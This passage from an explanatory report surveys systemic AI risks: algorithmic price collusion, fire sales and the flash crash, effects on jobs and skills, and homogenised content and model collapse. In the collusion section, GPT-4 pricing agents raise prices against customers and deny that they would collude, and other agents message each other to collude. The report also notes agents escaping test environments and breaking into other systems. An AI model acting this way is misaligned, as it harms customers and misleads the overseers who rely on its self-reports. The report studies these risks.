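General-purpose language models need no training in a particular market, so the objection about time mostly does not apply to them. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two copies of GPT-4 into the market that Calvano and colleagues had designed, with each copy setting the price for one firm. In every round, each copy received its costs, up to 100 rounds of past prices and its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written in the previous round. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperating with the competitor or even of the competitor being a program.

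Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions, running each 21 times for 300 rounds. One version included a repeated instruction not to do anything that would undermine profitability. The other included a reminder that pricing below the competitor usually means more sales. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, and the first brought the firms' combined profits close to those of a monopoly. If prices changed every hour, 300 rounds would take less than two weeks.

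The model's notes help explain why. Of their 88,419 sentences, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced the model's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The model then set higher prices than before, and it set lower prices when they inserted sentences about undercutting instead.

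A company might not notice any of this. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it answered that it wouldn't. A company that relied on this answer could act in good faith and still overcharge its customers. Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, said in a 2026 speech that "'The model did it' is not compliance." But both sets of instructions in the experiment look harmless, so it's unclear what a company should have written instead.

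In the August 2026 version of the paper, Fish and colleagues report that their results for the older GPT-4 also hold for GPT-5.2, as well as when demand fluctuates, when the firms are unequal and when they use different pricing programs. The experiments still use a simple market with no real customers and cover a single length of time. Several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have started using generative AI tools for pricing, which makes the experiments more relevant but doesn't show that those tools collude.

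### Fire sales

In financial markets, the bigger worry is that trading programs could all sell at once. Suppose a fund holds shares worth 100 million, bought with 20 million of its own capital and 80 million of borrowed money. Its lenders limit its holdings to five times its capital. If share prices fall by 5 percent, the holdings are worth 95 million and the capital shrinks to 15 million. The fund may now hold only 75 million in shares, so it has to sell 20 million worth.

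One fund's sales may hardly affect the market, but if many funds hold the same shares and sell together, prices fall again. Another 4 percent fall would reduce the fund's remaining 75 million in shares to 72 million and its capital to 12 million, so it would have to sell another 12 million. Each fund follows a sensible rule, but its sales lower prices and force the others to sell more. Economists call this a fire sale.

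Fire sales predate AI, but AI could make them worse. Funds whose models use the same data or make the same errors may buy the same stocks and sell them at the same time, which economists call herding. Programs also trade much faster than people, which leaves less time for buyers to step in or for someone to stop a faulty program.

### The flash crash of 2010

The usual precedent is the flash crash of May 6, 2010, when US share prices plunged within minutes and recovered most of the loss soon afterwards. In a joint report that September, the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission traced the crash to an already nervous market and one very large order. A mutual fund company wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell at a rate of 9 percent of the previous minute's trading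 volume, whatever the price.

This rule interacted badly with the programs of high-frequency traders, who buy and resell within seconds. They bought many of the contracts and then began selling them to each other. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more. This trading raised the volume, so the fund company's program sold faster. For example, if volume rises from 10,000 contracts a minute to 30,000, a 9 percent rule raises sales from 900 a minute to 2,700, even if there are no new buyers.

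An automatic safeguard at the exchange then stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds, and their price began to recover. Many individual shares kept falling because other traders' systems had paused when prices moved sharply. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 percent away from what the shares had been worth moments before, with some shares selling for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

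Researchers still dispute how much of the crash that order explains, since it was designed to be only a small part of the trading. A study led by the economist Andrei Kirilenko concluded that high-frequency traders made the crash worse but did not start it. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, and said these had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty the following year, but the size of his orders' effect on the crash is also disputed. If the effect was large, the crash is a weaker example of harm without bad intent.

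The programs of 2010 mostly followed simple rules and were not AI in today's sense. But the crash had both features of Perrow's normal accidents, because the programs affected each other in ways their users hadn't expected and too fast for people to step in. A five-second pause helped end the fall in the futures market, which suggests a remedy.

### What simulations of AI trading show

Researchers studying AI traders have looked at collusion as well as crashes. Fish and colleagues cite a simulation by the economists Dou, Goldstein and Ji in which speculators' Q-learning programs sustained profits above the competitive level, at the expense of other investors. Gary Gensler, then head of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, referred to such evidence when he warned that trading programs might cooperate without human involvement.

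The objection about time is weaker in financial markets, where Calvano and colleagues point out that programs could interact millions of times within days or even hours. But they warn that their results don't carry over directly, because supply and demand work differently in these markets and traders usually have less power over prices. Collusion among traders would also be a different kind of problem from a crash, because it could take money from other investors for years without making the market any less stable.

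### What financial regulators have said

The Bank of England warned in April 2025 that AI could lead financial firms to take similar positions and react alike in a crisis. It was warning of possible fire sales and did not report that one had happened. In August 2026, Andrew Bailey, who heads the Bank, wrote to the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20, a group of large economies. He wrote as chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions. His letter focused instead on cyberattacks, the most immediate concern about the newest AI models according to the FSB's press release (2026).

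Attackers could use AI to find and exploit software weaknesses faster and more cheaply. That would be misuse, but the model would be doing what its user wanted. The risk to the whole system comes from the suppliers that many banks share. *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Bailey's concern about "highly concentrated third-party service providers". If an attack shut down one large cloud company, many banks could lose access to their data on the same day, even if none had made a mistake. Bailey wants banks to be able to rebuild critical systems from scratch.

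In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* (Randall, 2026) cites a Canadian report that put the losses at about $5.4 billion. The outage shows how far a failure at one shared supplier can spread, although AI did not cause it. According to the same report, the share of Canadian financial institutions using AI rose from about 30 percent in 2019 to 50 percent in 2023. Wider use makes a shared failure more serious, but these figures don't show how many institutions rely on the same AI supplier.

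Much of what Bailey wrote about AI and cyber risk is a forecast. In its summary of the letter, the FSB says that AI "may have the ability" to change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk, but doesn't say that an AI-driven attack has already destabilised a financial system. British authorities issued guidance to financial firms in May 2026 on how to prepare for such attacks.

### The risk from paying for AI

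Bailey's letter also covers a risk that could arise even if no bank or fund had ever used an AI model. Investors have pushed up the prices of AI companies' shares, and more of them are buying with borrowed money. If the companies earn less than investors expect, prices could fall sharply. Investors who had borrowed would then have to sell, like the fund in the earlier example.

The companies also invest in each other. Randall reports that the FSB is concerned about such links between AI companies and the large cloud companies that sell them computing power. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends the money on the cloud company's services. The cloud company's sales rise, and investors may take this as a sign of strong demand. If the developer fails, the cloud company loses both its investment and a major customer.

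This is closer to the older meaning of systemic risk, in which losses spread from one institution to the next. Regulators can measure parts of it directly, such as share prices and borrowing. Bailey had already warned in an October 2025 letter that high asset prices might not fit the uncertain economic outlook (FSB, 2025). Nobody knows whether prices will fall or by how much, but the usual tools of financial regulation apply, such as limits on borrowing and rules on how much capital banks must hold. Those tools would do little about trading programs that react alike, which call for trading pauses and tests of how several programs behave together.

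### When AI agents interact

Language models increasingly work as agents, which means that they carry out tasks such as buying, selling and negotiating with little supervision. In a 2025 report on the risks of many advanced AI systems interacting, Lewis Hammond and colleagues distinguish three ways in which groups of agents can fail:

- **Miscoordination.** The agents want the same thing but don't manage to work together, as when two delivery robots block each other in a corridor.
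- **Conflict.** The agents want different things and leave everyone worse off, as Braess's drivers do when they all take the shortcut.
- **Collusion.** The agents cooperate when they should compete, as in the pricing experiments.

Whether a failure does harm depends on whose interests count. For example, when Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, profits fell, which was bad for the simulated firms but would have been good for their customers. Making agents better at cooperating could therefore reduce the first two kinds of failure and increase the third.

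In 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen noticed two sellers on Amazon asking millions of dollars for a textbook about flies, in what became a well-known case of two deployed programs failing together. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to be slightly cheaper. The other seller's program set its price at about 1.27 times the first's, perhaps because that seller didn't own the book and would have had to buy it first. Each time both programs adjusted, the price rose by about 27%. At that rate, a price of $100 passes $20 million after about 52 rounds. The book's price peaked at $23.7 million.

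Each rule made sense alone, and either seller could have prevented the problem by setting a maximum price. The harm was small because nobody had to buy the book. A similar feedback loop can do more harm when the programs' trades go through immediately, as in the flash crash.

Most of the evidence on language models still comes from experiments. Fish and colleagues kept their agents from communicating except through prices. They cite a 2026 experiment by the company Andon Labs in which models running simulated businesses could exchange messages and used them to collude. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes simulated companies, run by language models, that divided a market by concentrating on different products, without communicating directly. It also describes an online platform and its sellers separately learning to exploit the biases of AI agents that shop on people's behalf. The customers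 lost out even though the platform and the sellers had no agreement.

Reports of real harm from AI agents grew in the summer of 2026, but most concern agents that were not working as intended. Muncaster mentions several incidents in which agents got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Better training or a more secure test might have prevented that harm, but neither would necessarily help when each agent does what its owner wants.

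Testing agents one at a time can miss harm that they do together. Fish and colleagues chose GPT-4 because it did best in an earlier test of finding the most profitable price for a single seller with no competitors, which is what a company would want from it. The harm to customers appeared only when the researchers gave the same model to two competing sellers.

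## What does widespread use do to jobs and human skills?

AI can also affect what people learn to do. Suppose a law firm pays a trainee $60,000 a year, and the trainee's routine work, such as checking documents, is worth $60,000 to the firm, so the training costs the firm nothing. If an AI model can do the same work for $5,000, the firm is in effect paying $55,000 a year to train someone who may leave for a competitor. The firm does better to buy the software and hire lawyers who trained elsewhere. But if every firm does this, nobody trains new lawyers, and ten years later there are too few experienced ones.

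No single firm can fix this, because competitors could hire the people it trained. The problem therefore meets Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test for a structural risk. Incomes and the supervision of AI face similar risks, which are also systemic in the broad sense. Each company that replaces staff with software may save money, but Bengio and colleagues warn that AI adoption may shift earnings from workers to company owners. A doctor who relies on a good diagnostic tool may help patients, but if all doctors rely on it, the profession may get worse at noticing when the tool is wrong.

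### Young workers in the United States

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the best-known evidence that AI is already affecting entry-level jobs. It uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for many American employers. The main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026.

Researchers sorted occupations into five groups by how far language models could take over their tasks. They then compared workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed groups, which include software development and customer service, with workers of the same age in the other three. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of young workers fell by about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the others.

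For every 100 young people who had worked in exposed occupations, there were now 89. If these occupations had kept pace with the rest, there would have been 110. The shortfall is 1 − 89/110, or 19 percent, up from 15 percent when the same calculation used data up to July 2025.

Experienced workers in exposed occupations had no comparable shortfall. Total employment at the firms rose by about 6 percent, and by about 4 percent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Employers hired fewer young people but did not let more of them go, and base pay hardly changed.

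Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly ask AI to do tasks for them, but not in those where they mostly ask it for help, which is a clue that AI is involved in the decline. This comparison uses data from the AI company Anthropic on how people use its model Claude. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces textbook knowledge more easily than knowledge from experience, which would explain why older workers have done better.

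### Could something else explain the gap?

Other changes at about the same time might explain the gap. Interest rates rose in 2022, technology companies cut back after hiring heavily in the pandemic, and remote work may have made it harder to train beginners. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap remained when they left out technology firms or computer jobs, and when they accounted for interest rates or remote work.

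Adjusting for education made a bigger difference. In the most exposed fifth of occupations, young people's employment fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. After adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the estimate was 9 points. There are two possible explanations, and the data can't distinguish between them. The pandemic may have disrupted students' education, and employers may have become less keen on graduates for reasons unrelated to AI. Or AI may be especially good at what students learn in college, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect.

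The exposed occupations were also falling behind before ChatGPT's release. They boomed early in the pandemic, but since mid-2020 they have fallen about 30 points relative to the least exposed ones. About 13 of those points reversed the boom, and that reversal was complete by November 2022. The other 17 took the exposed occupations well below their relative position in 2018 and 2019, which is hard to explain as a return to normal.

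Another reason for doubt is that the payroll sample includes few small firms. Between 2022 and 2024, the payroll data show a gap of 13.2 points, while an official survey of American households shows a gap of only 2.2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, but not on education, health and public administration. Some young people may have found work at small or new firms that the payroll sample misses. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused.

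### Users and non-users in Denmark

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) asked whether people and workplaces that use chatbots have fared differently from those that don't. An earlier version became well known as *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*. With Denmark's statistics office, they surveyed workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accountants, software developers and teachers. In late 2024, they got answers from 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours through December 2024.

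Chatbot users whose employers encouraged them earned about 9 percent more than comparable people who neither used chatbots nor got encouragement. But they had already earned more before chatbots existed. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore compared changes over time:

effect = (change in users' earnings) − (change in non-users' earnings)

The effects on earnings and hours were both close to zero, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2 percent. Even people who used chatbots daily, or who said they saved more than an hour a day, saw no difference in pay. Total hours worked changed no differently at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at other workplaces.

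Eighty-five percent of users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. Some had new tasks, such as checking AI output or writing rules for its use. Humlum and Vestergaard conclude that employers have so far adapted to AI by reorganising work.

The main weakness of this method is that it can't detect an effect that is the same for users and non-users. If every employer stopped hiring trainees because it expected AI to do their work soon, the difference between employers would still be zero. Humlum and Vestergaard looked for such effects and found that the 11 occupations kept a stable 20 percent share of all hours and earnings in Denmark, and that 99.5 percent of non-users said chatbots had not changed their pay. This is good evidence against a large effect on pay, but weaker evidence about hiring, because the survey covered people who already had jobs in these occupations.

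### Why the American and Danish results differ

Both studies found fewer young workers in occupations exposed to AI, but no general loss of jobs. They disagree on whether AI is responsible.

| | United States | Denmark |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Payroll records up to June 2026 | Survey linked to official records, up to December 2024 |
| Comparison | Young people in more and less exposed occupations | Users and non-users in the same exposed occupations |
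| Main result | 19 percent shortfall at ages 22 to 25 | No average effect above 2 percent on earnings or hours |
| Main weakness | Other causes may have hit the same occupations | Misses effects that reach users and non-users alike |

In Denmark, the early-career share of employment fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024, from about 8 percent. If encouraging chatbot use had lowered a workplace's share of early-career workers by more than a third of a percentage point, Humlum and Vestergaard would have detected it. About 43 percent of workplaces encouraged chatbot use, so adoption there could explain at most 0.14 points (0.43 × 0.33), less than a quarter of the fall.

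The American data run 18 months longer, and AI models improved a lot in that time. This can't be the whole explanation, because the gap in the American payroll data was already large in 2024. Employment law is not an obvious explanation either, since Danish employers can hire and fire about as easily as American ones.

The choice of comparison may matter more. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that some employers may have frozen hiring in anticipation of AI. Only the American method would pick this up, because it compares occupations rather than employers. But it would also pick up a downturn in office work unrelated to AI.

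Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't repeat the Danish test because ADP's data don't identify firms. But they found that young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell furthest, by about 19 percent, in the states where people use Claude most. This is consistent with an effect of AI, although those states may differ in other ways too.

### Newer evidence on young workers

*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski and Lee, 2025), whose data now extend into 2026, compares occupations by how much their exposure to AI grew as the technology improved. Between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2026, the number of workers under 30 fell by about 9 percent in the quarter of occupations where exposure grew most and rose by about 3 percent in the quarter where it grew least. The fall was about 15 percent among young people without a bachelor's degree, which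 a drop in demand for graduates alone can't easily explain.

Two papers from September 2026 seem to conflict on how recent college graduates are doing in the job market. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no jump in American graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one did not reveal a significant rise either. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent for graduates in the most AI-exposed subjects.

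Both findings could be right. Fairlie and Wu's main results cover graduates in all subjects, so worse outcomes in a few subjects might not show up in the average. Unemployment figures also don't capture lower pay, because a graduate who takes a low-paid job in a shop counts as employed. The Census Bureau paper attributes part of the fall in earnings to graduates moving into lower-paying sectors.

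The Burning Glass Institute and a group called RAISE US estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace (Irwin and Brown, *1m+ missing jobs*, November 2026). The number of such jobs has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million. The estimate assumes that the old trend would have continued, and the researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. An October analysis by the Yale Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

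There is fairly strong evidence that the entry-level job market has weakened in American occupations exposed to AI, but the evidence that AI caused most of the decline is weaker. There is little sign so far of a general loss of jobs. A slowdown in hiring could still do lasting damage, because the resulting shortage of experienced workers would appear only years later.

### What economists expect in the long run

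Forecasts of AI's economic effects vary widely, and Humlum and Vestergaard contrast two of them. In 2025, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade.

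Some economists expect people to keep working because earlier machines, despite causing hardship for the workers they displaced, were followed by new kinds of work, and many people's wages eventually rose. Others reply that this depended on people being better than machines at something. If AI could do nearly every task more cheaply than a person, they argue, it could do the new work too. Bengio and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to whether economists think AI will reach that point.

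The effect also depends on which part of a job AI takes over. If AI does the expert part, more people can do the job, so employment tends to rise and wages tend to fall. If it does the beginner's part, the job requires more skill, so wages tend to rise and employment tends to fall. The second pattern would help people who are already experienced and make it harder for others to gain experience.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 economists and 52 AI experts, among others, between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents forecast labour force participation, the share of American adults who have a job or are looking for one, which was 62.6 percent in 2025. The economists' median forecast for 2050, as reported in HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force*, was 59.2 percent if AI progresses slowly and 55 percent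 if it progresses rapidly. The economists expect participation to fall even with slow progress, partly because the population is ageing.

In the rapid scenario, the middle 80 percent of forecasts ranged from 45.5 to 61 percent. The economists all assumed the same pace of progress, so better forecasts of AI's abilities alone would not settle their disagreement.

### Accepting the machine's answer

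People who keep their jobs may spend more time checking what AI produces. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, makes these checks less reliable. This bias predates today's AI, and in fields such as aviation, researchers have found that people follow an automated system's wrong advice and miss problems it fails to flag.

Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions, some of which were wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a mistake when doing so took extra effort, and those who viewed AI favourably corrected fewer mistakes. In another experiment, people who wrote with a chatbot shifted their opinions towards those it suggested.

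Experts can make the same kind of error, even though a doctor or judge has more reason to be careful than someone doing a labelling task that matters little to them. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence of automation bias in medical diagnosis. The strength of this bias seems to depend on the task, the software's design and whether anyone holds the user responsible for mistakes.

Errors can rise sharply when people check an AI tool's output less carefully. Suppose a tool misreads 5 percent of scans and the doctors who review its output catch 80 percent of its mistakes, so 1 percent of scans are wrong. If the doctors come to trust the tool and catch only 40 percent, 3 percent of scans are wrong, three times as many, although the tool hasn't changed.

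### Losing a skill and gaining one

Unlike automation bias, which occurs while someone is using a tool, deskilling would be a loss of skill that remains when the tool is gone. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced such a tool, looking only at examinations done without it.

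In the three months before the centres introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 percent. In the three months afterwards, doctors working without AI found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients, or 22.4 percent. The rate fell by 6 percentage points, or about a fifth of the original rate. Bengio and colleagues incorrectly describe this as a drop of 6 percent.

The study was not randomised, so the patients examined without AI afterwards may have been less likely to have adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. It involved only 19 doctors, all experienced, so it can't show what happens to people who train with AI from the start. It also can't show whether the doctors had lost a skill or were just paying less attention, which might be easier to reverse. If AI helps doctors find more adenomas whenever it is switched on, patients could still be better off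 overall.

Evidence on everyday thinking is weaker. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of 666 people in which heavier users of AI tools rated their own critical thinking lower. But people who dislike thinking hard may use AI more, and self-ratings are a poor measure of ability.

Other research has found that workers can learn from AI. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer support agents whose company gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies. With it, the agents resolved 15 percent more problems an hour on average, and the less experienced agents gained most. When the assistant broke down, agents who had used it still worked faster than they had before getting it, which suggests they had learned from it.

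The design of a tool may explain part of the contrast. A suggested reply shows a new agent what a good answer looks like. A box around an adenoma shows the doctor where it is, but may give them less reason to search the rest of the screen.

AI may also help people enter new kinds of work. Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have changed occupation since ChatGPT came out. Those who switched saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than other Danish workers did. This could mean that chatbots gave them expertise they lacked, or just that chatbots appeal to people who are new to a job. Even if chatbots helped, the study can't show whether these workers could now manage without them.

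### From weaker skills to weaker institutions

Some researchers think individual losses of skill could add up to a problem for society. They argue that people who let AI do their thinking get worse at judging its output, and so supervise it poorly in places such as hospitals and courts. If officials can no longer tell when a system is wrong, or explain why they followed it, the public can't hold the institution to account. The damage might also spread to other institutions once it passes some threshold. Some writers go further and expect people to lose all influence over institutions.

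Fewer entry-level jobs could make this worse. A senior accountant can spot a suspicious figure partly because they once prepared hundreds of accounts by hand. If software now prepares them and firms hire fewer juniors, fewer people will have that experience, even if current accountants keep their skills.

The evidence for effects on individuals is stronger than the evidence for harm to institutions. The colonoscopy study suggests that some people get worse at a task after using AI, and the labelling experiment shows that reviewers let errors through, but neither study measured effects on institutions. Bengio and colleagues call it "highly speculative" that individual effects could accumulate into wider harm, and say that researchers lack methods to detect or measure this.

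Employers can also respond by having staff do some of their work without AI to keep in practice. Bengio and colleagues mention "reliance drills", in which an organisation tests whether its staff depend too heavily on AI. Losing a skill isn't always harmful, and the skills worth protecting are those people need to catch a machine's mistakes. Few people can do long division quickly, but this hasn't undermined accounting, because calculators almost never make mistakes.

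Researchers could test each step with better data. For jobs, Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the ideal data would be frequent records of every worker's age and occupation. If those records also included each employer's use of AI, researchers could make a comparison like the Danish one with American data. Following the same people for ten years would show whether fewer of them become experienced professionals.

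To measure the effect on skills, hospitals could introduce an AI tool at randomly chosen sites and regularly test how well doctors at every site perform without it. To measure oversight, an organisation could plant errors in AI output and record how many its staff catch each year. The effect on institutions is the hardest to test. Researchers could compare courts or agencies that adopted AI at different times, and check whether those where staff catch fewer planted errors also make more wrong decisions and take longer to correct them.

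## What does widespread use do to shared knowledge and public debate?

People who write with AI can each produce better work while their work as a whole becomes more alike. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) showed this in an experiment in which 293 people each wrote an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group wrote alone, the second could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and the third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had access to AI.

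| Compared with writing alone | One AI idea | Up to five AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.4% higher | 8.1% higher |
| Usefulness (mainly whether it could become a published book) | 3.7% higher | 9.0% higher |
| Similarity to the group's other stories | Up by 10.7% of the range | Up by 8.9% of the range |

Doshi and Hauser measured similarity with software that converts a text into a list of numbers representing its content. They scored how close each story was to the average of the others in its group, from 0 to 100. Scores for stories that people wrote alone spanned 8.10 points. Access to one AI idea had a clear but small effect, raising the average score by 0.87 points, or 10.7 percent of that range.

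The least creative writers gained the most, while the most creative gained almost nothing. Writers with access to AI also produced stories about 5 percent closer to the AI's ideas, so they seem to have anchored on those ideas. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma. Each writer has a reason to ask for an idea, just as each firm in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model has a reason to buy the shared hiring tool, but readers end up with less variety in the stories they can choose from.

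### Can better tools or incentives restore variety?

Later studies have mostly confirmed the loss of variety but found ways to limit that loss. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared people's and language models' ideas for new products that students might buy. The models' ideas were seven times as likely to rank in the top 10 percent, but they were more alike. Newer models produced more varied ideas than older ones, though still less varied than people's. Combining ideas from several companies' models and giving a model different characters to play both brought variety closer to the human level.

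*Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended Doshi and Hauser's experiment by using story ideas from ten different AI personas. The stories were as varied as those of people writing without AI, which suggests that the loss of variety in the original experiment came partly from giving everyone the same assistant with the same instructions.

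People may also try harder to be original when they are paid for it. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) reports two trials, one with 200 people writing stories and one with 400 writing product pitches. Some participants could earn a bonus for originality and others for technical quality. Among those with AI, the originality bonus led to more varied writing, although the difference was statistically significant only in the larger trial. Participants offered this bonus kept using AI but copied less of its text. Their writing was still less varied than that of people without AI. Participants with more AI experience also wrote more alike, so practice alone may not make writing more varied.

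The loss also depends on how many people use AI. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, measure variety as the average difference between two texts picked at random. If a share x of people use AI, variety is

D(x) = (1 − x)² × D₀ + x² × D₂ + 2x(1 − x) × D₁

where D₀ is the average difference between two texts by people working alone, D₂ is the difference between two texts by people using AI, and D₁ is the difference between one of each. With invented values of 0.6 for D₀ and D₁ and 0.3 for D₂, variety is 0.6 when nobody uses AI, 0.525 when half do and 0.3 when everyone does. The second half of the population to adopt AI therefore reduces variety three times as much as the first half, so a study done early in adoption could make the problem look minor.

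In one task, Nguyen and colleagues asked people to explain why the stars might be disappearing one by one. Some blamed aliens, and one suggested that the world is an illusion whose artist is erasing the stars. The AI's sample answers were all versions of dark matter drifting across the galaxy. Variety fell most when people copied AI answers. When the AI supplied ideas and people wrote the text, variety was slightly lower than without AI for stories and higher for scientific hypotheses. Using several models also helped preserve variety in most cases. Nguyen and colleagues simulated adoption by mixing texts from separate groups, so they did not observe people choosing whether to use AI.

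### Similar wording or similar ideas?

Texts can use the same words for different ideas, and most studies don't separate wording from ideas. Separating them is easier in computer code, because researchers can compare how a program is written with how it solves the problem. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, examined 61,565 programs submitted to 285 competitions on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests.

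Programmers set a number called a random seed so that others can reproduce their results. Almost any number will do, but many choose 42, a joke from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. When ChatGPT came out, about 42 percent of submissions with a seed used this number. By May 2026, 92 percent did.

The wording of the code also became more alike after ChatGPT's release, especially in routine parts such as variable names and the commands for loading data. Burtch found no significant change in how varied the contestants' approaches were, and he suggests that programmers choose the method themselves and leave the details to the AI. But in one of his checks, approaches were also somewhat more alike in contests where more of the code comments looked AI-written, though the increase was about half as large as for wording. The result may also not hold outside Kaggle, which rewards people for beating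 others. Someone who only wants working code may let the AI choose the method too.

Repeated use could also narrow the way people write. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, model authors who gradually adjust their style towards an AI's. In the long run, an author's style becomes

(1 − λ) × the author's preferred style + λ × the AI's style

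where λ is the strength of the pressure to conform. For example, one author likes to use a certain phrase in 2 percent of sentences, another in 10 percent, and the AI uses it in 20 percent. If λ is 0.75, the authors end up at 15.5 and 17.5 percent, and the gap between them shrinks from 8 points to 2.

If the company keeps retraining the AI on both authors' writing, the AI's rate settles at 6 percent and the authors' rates at 5 and 7 percent. Retraining changes the shared style, but the gap between the authors is still 2 points. An AI that adapts to each author can preserve more of the difference. Some convergence is useful because standard language is easier to read, but authors may conform too much if they ignore how much readers value their distinctiveness. The model covers style rather than ideas, and its simulations use artificial data.

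### How much of the web is AI text?

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that in August 2026, 24 percent of web pages contained text that AI had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. They analysed more than 5 million pages and corrected for errors by AI detectors. The share was 27.5 percent on the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses, and 11.6 percent on the most connected ones, such as Wikimedia's. Well-connected sites tend to attract more readers, so the share of pages with AI text probably overstates how much AI text people read.

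In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (2026), Dolezal, Alam and colleagues sampled English-language websites from the Internet Archive and classified about 35 percent of new sites published by mid-2025 as AI-generated or AI-assisted. According to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*, they tested six common beliefs about the effects of AI text and found support for two, that content is becoming more alike and that its tone is becoming more positive. The study's abstract, quoted in FlowingData's *Estimating how much text on the internet is generated* (2026), reports no significant evidence that more AI text makes the web less accurate or less varied in style.

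This is nearly the reverse of what Burtch found for code, where wording converged more clearly than substance. One possible reason is that a company filling a website may leave the whole text to AI, while a Kaggle contestant has to solve a problem better than competitors do.

### How rare cases disappear from models

Developers train language models largely on text from the web, so newer models learn partly from text that older ones generated. This can cause a gradual loss of quality or variety, called model collapse.

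In a simple example, a model is trained on 100 texts, three of which mention a rare disease, and learns that 3 percent of texts mention it. The model then writes 100 new texts, which replace the originals as training data for the next model. On average, three of the new texts will mention the disease, but the chance that none will is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. If just one does, the chance that the following set has none is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent. Once no text mentions the disease, later models can't learn about it.

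*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) shows that in this simple setting, something that appears in a share q of the original texts eventually disappears with probability 1 − q. The disease appears in 3 percent of the original texts, so it has a 97 percent chance of disappearing and a 3 percent chance of ending up in every text. The variety is lost through chance alone, since the models make no errors of their own here.

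They also tested a small language model on Wikipedia articles, training each generation on text produced by the one before. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation responded with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When they mixed a random 10 percent of the original data into each round of training, performance fell only slightly.

### Does keeping the original data prevent collapse?

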